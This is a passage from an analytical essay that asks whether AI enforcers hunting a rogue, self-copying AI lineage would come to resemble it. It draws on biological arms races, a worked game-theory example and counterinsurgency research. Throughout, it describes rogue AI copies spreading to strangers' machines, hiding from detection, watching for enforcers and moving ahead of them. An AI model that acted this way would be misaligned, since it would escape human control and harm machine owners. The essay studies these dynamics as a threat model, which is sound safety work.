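Dawkins and Krebs thought that arms races between species competing for the same thing were unlikely to be important, because competitors tend to diverge. Two species of finch that eat the same seeds do better if one moves on to larger seeds. This is a problem for Vermeer's digital vermin, which would compete with a rogue AI for processors. Vermin that settled on machines the rogue AI hadn't reached would meet less resistance and could make more copies. After enough generations, most of the vermin might be on strangers' computers, hardly competing with the rogue AI.

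Rivals within one species have less room to diverge, and Dawkins and Krebs expected races over the same trait to matter more there, for example when males fight over mates. If enforcers and rogue AI ran on the same open-weight model, they would be more like members of one species. They would have similar strengths to build on, and both could use any published technique that made the model faster.

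*Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) describes a computer simulation in which digital predators and prey evolved together. As the prey got better at avoiding predators, they tried a wider range of strategies, which the paper describes as exploration without escalation. The prey also became better at finding food, apparently because they reused parts of their methods for sensing and avoiding predators. If anything similar happened to a lineage of rogue AI, enforcers could accidentally teach it skills that made it more dangerous in general. The digital prey were much simpler than AI agents, though, and had no operators or owners.

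### How escalation stops

Dawkins and Krebs described four possible outcomes of an arms race. One side can drive the other to extinction, or reach its own optimum and so prevent the other from reaching one. Both sides may also settle at a point where neither gains by changing, as flowers and bees may have done. Finally, the race can cycle indefinitely.

Trade-offs often produce a settled outcome or a cycle. A rabbit with stronger legs needs more food. When rabbits are only slightly slower than foxes, the extra speed may be worth the extra food, but once most rabbits are getting away, each further gain saves fewer of them. Selection for speed stops when a further gain would lose as many rabbits to hunger as it saved from foxes. Foxes face a similar limit, and the two speeds may stop changing.

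A cycle starts when a trait keeps using up resources after it stops being useful. Suppose a plant becomes so poisonous that almost no insect can eat it. Insects that use energy to resist the poison gain nothing, so resistance becomes rarer. The plants are then using resources to make poison they no longer need, so less poisonous plants spread. Eventually a little resistance helps insects again, and the escalation restarts.

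In the models of Nuismer and colleagues, cycles appear only if selection from the opponent is strong enough and some other pressure pulls the traits back towards intermediate values. Brockhurst and colleagues report that biologists have documented the de-escalating phase less well than the escalating one.

A rabbit bears the whole burden of having strong legs, but an enforcer's operators don't automatically bear the harm it does. If an enforcer wipes a stranger's computer, most of the harm falls on the stranger, and the operators might hardly notice. Operators have a reason to limit the electricity and money an enforcer uses, but they have a reason to limit collateral damage only if they face liability or public anger, or care about bystanders. Otherwise, neither of the mechanisms that halt escalation in nature would apply to collateral damage.

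### An illustration: a contest with restraint

Operators who redesign an enforcer choose how hard to fight, so game theory describes them better than a model of breeding does. The numbers in the example below are invented and only illustrate how stakes, costs and resources interact.

An enforcer puts effort x into removing a rogue copy, and the rogue puts effort y into surviving. The enforcer's chance of success is mx/(mx + y). The number m measures the enforcer's advantage in resources, such as the data centres that Vermeer hoped would make up for its constraints. If m is 4, each unit of the enforcer's effort counts as much as four of the rogue's.

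Success is worth V_E to the enforcer's operators, and survival is worth V_R to the rogue. A unit of effort costs them c_E and c_R. The enforcer chooses x to maximise V_E·mx/(mx + y) − c_E·x, and the rogue chooses y to maximise V_R·y/(mx + y) − c_R·y. Each side stops where one more unit of effort would cost as much as it gained. For the enforcer this means V_E·my/(mx + y)² = c_E, and for the rogue V_R·mx/(mx + y)² = c_R. Dividing one equation by the other gives:

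x/y = (V_E/c_E) / (V_R/c_R)

Each side's effort therefore depends on how much it has at stake compared with what effort costs it. The resource advantage cancels out.

Suppose both stakes are 100 and each unit of effort costs either side 1. Each unit of the enforcer's effort also does 3 units of harm to bystanders, so an enforcer that counts this harm has a unit cost of 4.

| Situation | Enforcer's effort | Rogue's effort | Enforcer's success | Harm to bystanders |
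|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts harm, equal stakes, m = 1 | 4 | 16 | 20% | 12 |
| Ignores harm, equal stakes, m = 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 75 |
| Counts harm, enforcer's stakes quadrupled, m = 1 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 75 |
| Counts harm, equal stakes, m = 4 | 6.25 | 25 | 50% | 18.75 |
| Counts harm, equal stakes, m = 16 | 4 | 16 | 80% | 12 |

The restrained enforcer exerts a quarter of the rogue's effort and wins 20% of the time. If its operators stop counting the harm, it wins half the time, which would tempt anyone who looked only at removals. By their original accounting, though, the change makes them worse off, because their expected gain rises from 20 to 50 while their cost, including the harm, rises from 16 to 100.

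Quadrupling the stakes has exactly the same effect as ignoring the harm. The operators still count every damaged computer, but they accept the damage because they now value a removal four times as much. A government could sincerely keep its rules about bystanders and still cause as much harm as one that had abandoned them. To tell whether an enforcer is converging, an observer would need to look at the harm per removal as well as the rules.

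A resource advantage, by contrast, lets the enforcer win more often without giving up its restraint. With m = 4 it wins half the time while still exerting a quarter of the rogue's effort, though it would need m = 36 to win nine times out of ten. Harm rises from 12 to 18.75 as m goes from 1 to 4, because both sides try hardest when the contest is even, as in the model of running speeds. At m = 16 the rogue has less to gain from resisting, and harm falls back to 12 while the enforcer wins 80% of the time. A small advantage could therefore make the fight worse for bystanders, even though a large one could make it better.

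### The four traits as races

Speed is the clearest case of both sides competing on the same trait. A rogue copy survives if it spreads before the enforcer reaches it, so both gain from acting sooner. This would make them alike only in speed, since copying a model and finding one take different skills.

Stealth begins as a lock-and-key race, in which each side needs a different trait. The rogue AI has to hide and the enforcer has to detect it. The enforcer can keep getting better at detection without learning to hide. But if the rogue AI watches for enforcers and moves its copies when it sees one, the enforcer has to hide too. Both sides would then need both traits and would become more alike. Whether this happens depends largely on whether the rogue copies can escape in time.

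*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models AI attackers and defenders in finance whose abilities grow in response to each other. The model gives a reason not to rely on detection, because defenders have to regain the ability to detect attackers each time attackers improve, whereas completely removing a dangerous capability from a system also protects against all later attackers. This advantage of prevention grows as AI advances faster. Better detection can even backfire, since an attacker with a fixed amount of effort may put more of it into irreversible damage.

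Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative, and their work is preliminary. Their conclusion about irreversible harm also follows partly from an assumption that review can't stop an irreversible action in time. The point about detection depends less on that assumption and applies fairly well to rogue lineages. For example, an update that fixes the flaw a lineage uses to enter a machine will keep working however well the lineage learns to hide, at least until it finds another way in.

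Both sides gain from having more computing power, which makes it a same-trait race, but seizing resources is only one way to get that power and is neither kind of race itself. In the worked example, a high m helps the enforcer whether it comes from stolen or rented processors. An enforcer would therefore have little reason to seize any unless its lawful supply ran out.

Tolerance of collateral damage enters the example through c_E, the penalty the enforcer places on effort. The two sides don't race over it either, because a rogue AI's indifference to bystanders doesn't directly defeat an enforcer's concern for them in the way that a faster rabbit defeats a slower fox. A decision by the operators can change the enforcer's tolerance suddenly, without any gradual contest over the trait, which makes it hard to predict from biology. The enforcer's concern could still shape the rogue AI's lineage,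 whose copies might drift towards machines that people depend on simply because enforcers were more hesitant to attack them there.

### Limits of the models

The example models a single contest, with no learning or accumulated distrust, so it can't show whether constraints that operators loosen after a defeat stay loose. It also treats m as fixed, although a lineage that took over more processors would reduce the enforcer's advantage. It assumes that both sides know what they could win and what they must give up to compete, and that they respond sensibly. That is a strong assumption about frightened officials and a stronger one about a rogue AI. The formula for success is also a convenient choice, and the results could be quite different if a small lead in effort usually decided the outcome.

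Two sides that spend equal effort may also behave differently. The rogue might spend its 25 units on hiding while the enforcer spends its 25 on reading network records. We can use the example to estimate how hard each side would fight and roughly how much harm the enforcer would do, but whether they'd fight in the same way depends on the kind of race.

McLean and colleagues' model gives speed no drawbacks, so speeds can increase forever. It also keeps both populations constant by assuming that a newborn immediately replaces each animal that dies. That is reasonable for foxes and rabbits over the long run. But the operators of enforcers want to eliminate all rogue copies, and a model with constant populations cannot represent their success. If the enforcers removed copies faster than the lineage could replace them, the conflict might end before either side had changed much.

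The enforcer and the rogue AI would be new to each other, though, and Brockhurst and colleagues, writing about parasites that have just moved to a new host, expect new interactions to change both parties rapidly. An enforcer might therefore change most in its first months, when its operators would have the least experience to judge by.

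## Arms races measured in living organisms

Biologists have measured arms races on the African savannah, in laboratory flasks and inside tumours. Their results give some evidence of how alike two opponents are after a long contest. No organism corresponds exactly to an enforcer. A predator hunts individuals one at a time, as an enforcer would hunt copies. A virus that multiplies through a population of bacteria is more like a rogue lineage, so the bacteria's defences correspond to the enforcers.

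### Speed on the savannah

Wilson, Hubel and colleagues (2018), in *Biomechanics of predator–prey arms race in lion, zebra, cheetah and impala*, fitted wild animals in northern Botswana with collars that tracked their position and movement, and recorded more than 220,000 strides from 28 animals. They also took small hind-leg muscle samples from the four species and measured the power of single fibres in a laboratory.

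| Animal | Speed that 98% of strides stayed below | Muscle fibre power (watts per kilogram) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 72 km/h | 107 |
| Impala | 50 km/h | 88 |
| Lion | 50 km/h | 108 |
| Zebra | 38 km/h | 88 |

Cheetahs and impala outperformed lions and zebra in speed, acceleration and turning, as you would expect if each predator had escalated together with its prey. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the abilities of each pair closely match, meaning that predators catch enough prey to live on and enough prey escape. The cheetah's speed advantage over the impala was about the same as its advantage over the lion. The two predators had almost identical muscle power, as did the two prey species, with the predators about 20% ahead. The gap between predator and prey was statistically clear for lions and zebra but not for cheetahs and impala alone. By these measures a cheetah resembles a lion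 at least as much as it resembles an impala.

On average, the predators accelerated 37% harder than their prey and braked 72% harder, but turned only 10 to 15% better. Wilson and colleagues simulated the last two strides of a hunt to find out why a predator needs an advantage at all. They had no real chases to study because no collared predator chased a collared prey animal, according to AFP's report *Big cats in evolutionary arms race with prey* (2018).

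In the simulation, the prey chooses its move and the predator reacts one stride later. Prey did best by running at moderate speed and turning. An animal near its top speed can do little except keep going, so the predator can predict where it will be. Cutting the predators' abilities below about 80% of the real level steeply increased the number of hunts needed for each kill.

A rogue copy would also choose its moment to move, and the enforcer would have to react. If the comparison holds, an enforcer only as fast as its target would lose too often, so operators would still be under pressure to remove delays. But more speed isn't always better for a predator. *Cheetahs, Acinonyx jubatus, balance turn capacity with pace when chasing prey* describes how cheetahs sprint to close the distance, then slow down five to eight seconds before the end of the hunt so they can turn with their prey. Wilson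 and colleagues add that more powerful muscles might make an animal less energy-efficient or less robust.

Predators that lack the speed for a chase can use surprise. The model predicted a low success rate for lions hunting impala, and lions do take impala opportunistically, without an open pursuit. For a single African wild dog hunting an impala, the model predicted success 8.2% of the time, compared with 15.5% in the wild, which would fit with the dogs relying on opportunistic captures too. If operators slow an AI enforcer down with approval steps, stealthy versions might similarly do best, since they don't have to outrun a target that hasn't noticed them. A safeguard against one of the four traits could then encourage another.

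The collars recorded animals as they are now, so they can't show whether cheetahs and impala sped up because of each other. A similar explanation for the North American pronghorn, which can run at 100 km/h, is in doubt. Textbooks have attributed its speed to *Miracinonyx trumani*, an extinct cat that resembled the cheetah. But according to *Elbow-joint morphology in the North American ‘cheetah-like’ cat Miracinonyx trumani*, recent studies suggest that the cat was a generalist that could still grapple with its prey, an ability that conflicts with being built for fast pursuit. Observers could also wrongly conclude that an enforcer and a rogue AI became fast because of each other.

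### Bacteria and the viruses that infect them

Bacteria reproduce so quickly that researchers can watch their arms race with phages, the viruses that infect them, from the beginning. The phages in most of these experiments must burst a cell open to spread. To enter a cell, a phage attaches to a molecule on the cell's surface. Bacteria can resist by changing or losing that molecule, and phages can respond by evolving a new way to attach.

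In many early experiments, the race ended almost at once. The bacteria became resistant, the phages sometimes overcame that resistance, and the bacteria then evolved a defence that the phages never broke (Koskella and Brockhurst, 2014, *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*). One reason may be that a bacterium can lose a surface molecule in many ways, while a phage has few ways to attach to a changed one. The laboratory strains may also have been poor at adapting after decades in culture.

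Buckling and Rainey (2002), in *Antagonistic coevolution between a bacterium and a bacteriophage*, studied a bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, and a phage that kept evolving in response to each other. Experiments with this pair have run for about 450 bacterial generations. Over time the bacteria came to resist more types of phage, and the phages came to infect more types of bacteria. Separate populations also diverged, with the phages in each flask adapting to the bacteria they had evolved with. If enforcers behaved like this, two governments that began with the same system could end up with quite different ones.

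But the escalation slowed as broad resistance and broad infectivity increasingly reduced fitness, according to *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011). Koskella and Brockhurst put the change at about 250 bacterial generations. Bacteria that alter their surface molecules to keep phages out also impair those molecules' other functions, and phages that can infect many types of bacteria seem to grow more slowly. The arms race then gave way to the fluctuating Red Queen pattern, in which common types keep losing out to rare ones.

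This weakens the idea that a longer fight always pushes both sides further. The contest was also a lock-and-key race, so hundreds of generations of escalation didn't make the two sides alike. The bacteria's main defence is roughly like patching a flaw in a computer.

Food also affects how far a race escalates. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, grew six populations of the same bacterium and phage in rich broth and six in poor broth. Every two days they moved a hundredth of each culture into fresh broth, twelve times in all, freezing samples along the way. They then tested phages from each stage against bacteria from every stage, 14,400 combinations per population. If a race is escalating, phages should do better against bacteria from earlier stages than against those from later ones.

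This pattern appeared in five of the six rich populations but only two of the six poor ones. In three of the poor populations, resistance and infectivity fluctuated without a trend. Lopez Pascua and colleagues attribute the difference partly to resistance reducing fitness more when food is short. Hosts and parasites also meet less often in smaller populations, which makes resistance less useful. In soil, where resistance reduces fitness even more, the fluctuating pattern appeared from the start.

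Rich broth feeds the bacteria, and more bacteria feed more phages, so both sides gain. The closest equivalent would be computing power becoming cheaper for everyone, which might prolong the escalation between enforcers and rogue AI. This differs from a situation in which the operators have data centres that the lineage lacks.

Variety among the phages can also end an arms race. Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, grew the bacteria with one type of phage or with two. When there were two, the phages gained an advantage that halted the race, probably because no single set of mutations protected the bacteria against both. A rogue lineage that included several unrelated models might be hard to defend against for the same reason. The enforcers would then lose before they had time to become like the rogues.

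### Poisonous newts and resistant snakes

Newts of the genus *Taricha*, in western North America, carry a poison called tetrodotoxin in their skin. It blocks the sodium channels that nerves and muscles need to work, and some newts have enough to kill 10 to 20 people. Common garter snakes can survive eating them because changes in the snakes' own sodium channels stop the poison from binding well.

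Hanifin, Brodie and Brodie (2008), in *Phenotypic Mismatches Reveal Escape from Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared newts and snakes at 28 places between British Columbia and southern California. They measured the newts' poison and worked out how much of it would reduce a local snake to half its normal crawling speed. Snakes were generally more resistant where newts were more poisonous. But at ten of the places, the snakes' resistance so far exceeded the newts' poison that neither species could still be driving the other's evolution.

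That is the opposite of what the life–dinner principle would suggest, although a snake that swallows too poisonous a newt can lose its life as well as its dinner. At six of the ten places, however, the newts had little or no poison and the snakes had only about as much resistance as their ancestors, so there had hardly been an arms race. The stronger evidence comes from the other four, all in California, where fairly or very poisonous newts live alongside the most resistant snakes known. Hanifin and colleagues think that snakes escaped the race, at least for a time, through a few genes with large effects. Such a gene gives a snake so much resistance in one step that small differences between newts stop mattering.

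Very resistant snakes have this kind of lead, but they crawl more slowly. According to *Coevolution with toxic prey produces functional trade-offs in sodium channels*, many possible mutations would make the poison bind less tightly to the sodium channel, but few of them leave the channel working well enough. Resistance can evolve only through those few.

The newts may not be responding much to the snakes. In *The geographic mosaic of arms race coevolution*, Hague, Stokes and colleagues (2020) sampled 169 snakes and 138 newts at nine sites in Washington and Oregon. The snakes' resistance followed the local newts' poison more closely than the relatedness of the snake populations could explain. But the best predictor of the newts' poison was how closely the newt populations were related. The local environment and the snakes' resistance were weaker predictors. An enforcer could similarly change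 a great deal to keep up with a rogue lineage whose traits came mostly from the model it started as, and so come to resemble a rogue that had hardly changed.

The snakes also pick up the poison itself. After five weeks on a diet of poisonous newts, they still had it in their livers seven weeks later, according to *An Overview of the Anatomical Distribution of Tetrodotoxin in Animals*. This likeness fades, as a newly hatched snake clears half of a dose from its liver in about eight days. An enforcer that kept the passwords and hacking tools it found on rogue copies would also become more like them, but the collection would remain until its operators deleted it.

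The newt story is unusually simple, involving one poison and a few ion channels. Most traits through which species affect each other depend on many genes, according to *The Genetic Architecture of Venom Resistance*. Single leaps like the snakes' are therefore less likely elsewhere in nature, though not in software.

### Tumours and immune cells

T cells, the white blood cells that kill cancer cells, must multiply quickly once activated, so they switch to a fast but wasteful way of breaking down glucose called aerobic glycolysis. Many cancer cells do the same, because they also grow quickly and need building materials more than efficiency, according to *The Interplay between T Cells and Cancer*. The hunter therefore resembles its target, but the main reason seems to be that both need to multiply. T cells don't get the trait from tumours, since activation alone triggers the switch.

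Tumour cells and T cells use glucose in the same place, so one can starve the other. According to *Metabolic Interplay between the Immune System and Melanoma Cells*, Chang and colleagues showed in 2015 that a tumour's glucose consumption can restrict T cells and let the cancer progress. *The therapeutic implications of immunosuppressive tumor aerobic glycolysis* describes mouse experiments in which researchers increased the activity of genes that raise tumours' glucose use. Tumours that the mice would normally have rejected then grew, and T cells taken from them were worse at absorbing glucose. In a mouse sarcoma, drugs that block inhibitory signals to T cells raised the glucose level in the tumour and restored the T cells' function.

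Reinfeld and colleagues later found normal levels of glucose in human kidney tumours and in one type of mouse tumour, according to *New Developments in T Cell Immunometabolism and Implications for Cancer Immunotherapy*. Across several cancer models, myeloid cells, another part of the immune system, could absorb the most glucose, followed by T cells and then cancer cells. The cancer cells were better at taking up glutamine and fats. *Metabolic Bottlenecks and Opportunities* accordingly treats glucose as something many kinds of cell compete for. Tumours may well starve T cells in some cases, but this isn't the general rule that the 2015 result might suggest.

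Even where starvation happens, the T cells' large appetite is a weakness because it makes them depend on a supply that the tumour can use up. Enforcers running on the same hacked machines as a rogue lineage would have this problem, which Vermeer's digital vermin are meant to cause, but enforcers in a data centre wouldn't. T cells also draw on the body's own blood supply, which makes them closer to a tenant using the building's electricity than to a thief. They are evidence that both sides of a conflict can consume more, but little evidence about whether the defenders would start to steal.

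### Borrowed weapons and damaged bystanders

Some bacterial defences evolved from the same kinds of mobile DNA they now defend against. Bacterial genomes contain mobile genetic elements, stretches of DNA (including viruses) that can copy themselves or move between cells, often harming the cell. Many of these elements have lost the ability to spread independently and evolved to help the cell, most often by defending it against viruses and other mobile elements, as Benler and Koonin (2022) describe in *Recruitment of Mobile Genetic Elements for Diverse Cellular Functions in Prokaryotes*.

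The borrowing goes in both directions. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of defense systems in mobile genetic elements* reports that researchers have identified about 400 defence systems in bacteria and other simple cells, and that these are often more common in mobile elements than in the rest of the chromosome. Rocha and Bikard (2022), in *Microbial defenses against mobile genetic elements and viruses*, argue that the systems carried by mobile elements presumably evolved to benefit those elements. A cell may benefit from them while it and the element face a common threat, and can take them over after the element has decayed. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* calls such systems "guns for hire". One phage uses its own version of CRISPR, a bacterial system that recognises and cuts foreign DNA, to disable another of the bacteria's defences.

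Operators might similarly capture a rogue copy's hacking tools and give them to their enforcers. The enforcers would then have the rogue's weapons, but not necessarily any of the four traits. The elements that Benler and Koonin describe stopped spreading by themselves before they became useful to the cell, which is a hopeful precedent for taking a rogue AI's methods without its self-copying. But many of the cell's weapons are enzymes that cut DNA, and if unchecked they can destroy the genome they are supposed to protect. They can also evolve into parasites themselves.

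Evidence on harm to bystanders is thinner. Some infected bacteria kill themselves, which stops the phage from reaching their neighbours, but these cells aren't bystanders because the phage had already entered them. Damage that an immune system does to healthy tissue is a closer equivalent to collateral damage. The body limits its T cells with brakes called checkpoints, and some tumours survive by activating them. *Targeting memory T cell metabolism to improve immunity* reports that doctors have tried to strengthen T cell therapy by blocking the checkpoints or adding chemicals that promote inflammation, and that some patients have suffered severe side effects. This looks a lot like operators loosening an enforcer's constraints because a rogue AI is exploiting them. However, people released these brakes, and we can't infer from the side effects whether an immune system evolves greater tolerance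 of damage during a long fight.

### Systems that people can redesign

The drawbacks that slow biological arms races come from having only one body. A snake can't swap its resistant sodium channels for ordinary ones when a hawk appears, so it always has the drawbacks of resistance. Operators can run a fast enforcer and a careful one side by side and choose between them for each machine. Enforcers could therefore escalate a trait further than an animal would, or avoid it on the machines where it does the most harm.

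People can also change the conditions under which something evolves. *Overcoming the growth–infectivity trade‐off in a bacteriophage slows bacterial resistance evolution* used the same bacterium and phage as Buckling and Rainey. The experiment had five regimes, three of which alternated between evolution and coevolution, and it produced phages that escaped a trade-off between growing well and infecting well. Bacteria were then slower to become resistant. If a few changes of schedule can get around a limit that seemed built into the phage, the limits on animals are a poor guide to the limits on software that its operators can rewrite.

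Operators who kept the rogue copies they caught could also use the test that Lopez Pascua and colleagues ran on thawed samples. If this month's enforcer beats last month's rogue copies but struggles against new ones, the race is probably escalating. If its results against old copies go up and down, the rogue lineage may be cycling through disguises, and operators could reuse old detection methods without giving the enforcer new powers.

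Biology is a much weaker guide to opponents that plan. A newt can't learn that a more resistant snake is on its way, but a rogue AI might read about a new enforcer and move its copies before the enforcer was released. Snakes also have no supervisor who can decide that hunting newts isn't worth the damage. Bacteria and tumours show what happens when restraint puts an organism at a disadvantage and nobody is responsible for it. Wars against insurgents are better evidence of what people do when they are responsible for restraint and are losing.

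## Statistics on whether matching an insurgent's methods wins wars

A government fighting guerrillas has much the same problem as the operators of an enforcer. Its army is far stronger than the enemy but has to find them among people it should protect, and officials decide how much harm to those people to accept. If governments usually won by copying insurgents' methods, operators would have a good reason to let their enforcers copy a rogue lineage. Political scientists have tested whether copying works, using data on nearly two hundred wars and records of violence in individual villages.

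An army can copy insurgents' tactics (such as ambushes), their organisation (small groups that live among the population) or their brutality towards civilians. Brutality is the closest parallel to an AI enforcer's tolerance of collateral damage, and researchers have studied it the most carefully of the three.

### Same approach and opposite approach

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) tried to explain why weak states and rebel movements win as often as they do. He listed 197 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He measured strength as population multiplied by the size of the armed forces, and halved the strong side's figure because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. The weak side won nearly 30% of these wars, and its share of wins rose over time.

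He sorted strategies into direct approaches, which attack the enemy's armed forces to destroy their ability to fight, and indirect approaches, which attack the enemy's will to continue. Guerrilla war is the weak side's indirect approach, because guerrillas avoid pitched battles and wear their opponent down. The strong side's indirect approach is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, above all the murder, rape and torture of people who aren't fighting. An army that answers guerrillas by attacking villagers therefore counts as matching its enemy's approach, even if the guerrillas attack only soldiers.

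Arreguín-Toft found all four combinations in the American war in Vietnam:

| Strong side | Weak side | Predicted winner | Example from Vietnam | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | Strong side | Battles against regular units | US won |
| Direct | Indirect | Weak side | Search-and-destroy missions against guerrillas | US lost |
| Indirect | Direct | Weak side | Bombing of North Vietnam | US lost |
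| Indirect | Indirect | Strong side | Phoenix, a programme to kill guerrilla leaders | US won |

He argues that when both sides use the same approach, nothing deflects the strong side's power and it wins quickly. When their approaches differ, the war drags on until the public or rival politicians on the strong side lose patience. The data fit this prediction. The strong side won 76% of the same-approach wars and lost 63% of the opposite-approach wars. Opposite-approach wars averaged 4.86 years, compared with 2.69 years for same-approach wars.

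But the 76% is weak evidence about imitation, because it includes wars such as the Gulf War of 1990–91, in which both sides had regular armies. The strong side won that war without copying its opponent, which chose to fight in a way that suited the strong side. The figure also includes Russia's long war against the Murids of the Caucasus, which Russia won by felling the forests that sheltered the fighters. Without separate win rates for the two kinds of war, we can't tell how often an indirect approach worked against guerrillas.

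The group of opposite-approach wars is also small, with only 22 of the 170 wars that had enough information. The strong side lost 14 of them. If it had won four of those 14, its loss rate would have been 45% instead of 63%. The list of cases wrongly shows Vietnam as a same-approach war, although Arreguín-Toft explains in a note that he counted it as opposite-approach. Correcting the list would change the percentages very little, but the error casts some doubt on the other classifications.

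A more serious problem is that some classifications depend on how a war went. Arreguín-Toft counted a bombing campaign as barbarism if a government kept accepting civilian deaths after its own assessments cast doubt on the bombing's effectiveness. A campaign that killed as many civilians but seemed to be working wouldn't have counted on those grounds. He also classified 29 wars by their final phase because the strategies had changed. For example, he classified the Second Boer War as a same-approach war because Britain ended it with concentration camps, in which up to 28,000 Boer women and children died. When a government tries several methods in turn, classifying the war by its final phase tends to record the successful one.

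Whether a war counts as won also depends on when the researcher measures the outcome. The publisher's summary of Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book *How the Weak Win Wars* uses his theory to explain how the United States won its war in Afghanistan within a few months in 2002, while the Soviet Union lost after a decade. The Taliban returned to power in 2021. Operators might likewise declare victory too early after clearing a rogue lineage from every machine they could see.

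Arreguín-Toft doesn't expect strong armies to become like guerrillas. He takes up the idea of Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, that competition makes competitors more alike, but argues that this happens among states that fear one another. After the Second World War, the United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union all prepared for fast mechanised warfare in Europe, while Algerian and Vietnamese rebels copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla war. Each strong army had equipment and training for its most dangerous rival, and couldn't easily use them for anything else. By the same logic, governments might build enforcers to resemble one another's systems. But software is much easier to adapt than an armoured division, so this would be a weaker obstacle to enforcers becoming like the rogue AI they hunt.

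### Organisation and restraint

Strong states have done worse against insurgents since the Second World War. Enterline and Magagnoli's *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed* examined 66 wars that foreign powers fought against insurgents. The foreign power won 24 of 33 before 1946 and 16 of 33 afterwards.

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, attribute the decline mainly to mechanisation. An army that lives off the land deals with villagers every day and learns who is who. Soldiers who travel in armoured vehicles with their own supplies learn much less, so they struggle to tell insurgents from everyone else. In data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, more mechanised armies were more likely to lose. Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq, one more mechanised than the other, and found the same pattern.

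Mechanisation spread in the same decades as nationalism and cheap modern rifles, which Arreguín-Toft lists as rival explanations for the strong side's defeats, and the data can't fully separate the three. If Lyall and Wilson are right, though, governments do better with an army organised a little more like its enemy, in close contact with the population. That doesn't require brutality. In Vietnam, small groups of US Marines lived in villages and defended them with local volunteers, which Arreguín-Toft considers militarily effective and within the laws of war, though slow. But nineteenth-century armies that lived off the land often took villagers' food, so their victories aren't evidence that an army would learn as much about a population without seizing anything from it.

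RAND researchers instead compared whole campaigns in detail. A 2010 study covered all 30 insurgencies that started and ended between 1978 and 2008, according to Small Wars Journal's *Lessons from Modern Insurgencies* (2013). *Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) added 41 more and divided each one into phases. The 2010 study concluded that governments could win a phase of a war by repression but usually didn't win the war that way. This distinction is useful to anyone judging an enforcer by its monthly results, but the finding doesn't prove that repression causes defeat, since a government may turn to repression because it is already losing.

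Yuri Zhukov studied almost 200 insurgencies since 1804 and found that democratic governments were more likely to succeed against them, though the importance of this depends on how strictly one defines success. Voters and courts limit what democracies' armies can do, so the finding counts against the assumption that constraints make a fighter less effective, which underlies the argument for matching a rogue AI's methods. However, democracies may succeed more often because they avoid wars they would lose. Operators of enforcers wouldn't have that choice if a rogue lineage was already spreading.

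### Harm to civilians

Most scholars think that indiscriminate violence, which makes no serious attempt to separate fighters from civilians, backfires on governments. People join the insurgents for revenge, or because staying neutral no longer keeps them safe. Lyall (2009) describes a review that cites more than a hundred studies and 45 historical cases in which such violence provoked more attacks. His own paper, *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, reached the opposite conclusion about Chechnya.

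Between 2000 and 2005, Russian gunners at two bases shelled 73 of the 147 populated places within their range. Lyall argues that they chose targets almost at random. At one base, military doctrine called for fire at unpredictable times, without evidence of enemy movement, to make travel dangerous for insurgents. At the other, he attributes the randomness to drunken soldiers and accidents, citing prosecutions and complaints from villagers. He paired each of 159 strikes with a similar place that the gunners hadn't hit at the time, matching on population, poverty, altitude, the presence of Russian troops and recent insurgent attacks, among other things. He counted insurgent attacks in the ninety days before and after each strike.

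| | Average attacks, 90 days before | Average attacks, 90 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Shelled places | 2.11 | 1.50 |
| Similar places not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 |

The difference between the two changes is about half an attack per strike, or a 24% reduction. Lyall found no sign that insurgents had simply moved to neighbouring villages. Strikes that killed or wounded people led to fewer attacks rather than more.

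Lyall estimates that the shelling prevented about 81 attacks, with a plausible range of 28 to 136. Those 81 attacks would have killed about 71 soldiers and members of pro-Russian militias. The shelling killed at least 265 people, more than three for every attack it prevented. He calls such violence morally abhorrent and stresses that his results don't justify it.

A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva doubts that this kind of artillery fire is random. Lyall's matching reduces the problem but can't account for anything the gunners knew about a village that he didn't. He looked only at the ninety days after a strike, and he couldn't compare shelling with a gentler policy because the Russian army hadn't tried one. Random shelling may also differ from reprisals, because villagers who think the gunners were drunk may be less eager for revenge than villagers whose homes the army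 destroyed as punishment.

In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (2011), Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Stathis Kalyvas compared which side controlled each hamlet at several points in time and found that American bombing shifted control towards the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas. Commanders didn't choose hamlets at random, so part of the shift might have happened without the bombs. To address this, the researchers compared similar hamlets and used instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to isolate differences in bombing unrelated to how the war was going in each place. The second method works only if those differences were in fact unrelated to the fighting, which nobody can fully check. The control ratings came from American officials, whose judgements may have been wrong.

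*Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), by Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro, tracked violence across Iraq from 2004 to 2009. Insurgent attacks in an area rose after Coalition forces killed civilians there and fell after insurgents did. Condra and Shapiro take this as evidence that civilians change what they tell the government's forces to punish whichever side harmed them. The reaction against insurgents didn't appear in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, and the reaction against the Coalition didn't appear in mixed areas. The main difficulty is that soldiers kill more civilians where the fighting is already getting worse. If Condra and Shapiro haven't fully removed that trend, some of the apparent backlash is the earlier escalation continuing.

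If they are right, each side gains from harming fewer civilians than the other. An army that copied its enemy's brutality would give up that advantage.

The Chechnya and Vietnam findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different outcomes. Insurgents who fully control a hamlet have few soldiers nearby to attack, so attacks can fall while the government loses the hamlet. Fear may also keep people quiet for ninety days without making them more loyal. But I don't see how either explanation removes the disagreement with the Iraqi results, which also came from counting attacks. Differences between the wars may explain it. Russia faced little opposition at home and was willing to keep shelling for years, while the Coalition's troops were going to leave Iraq eventually.

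### What selection bias leaves uncertain

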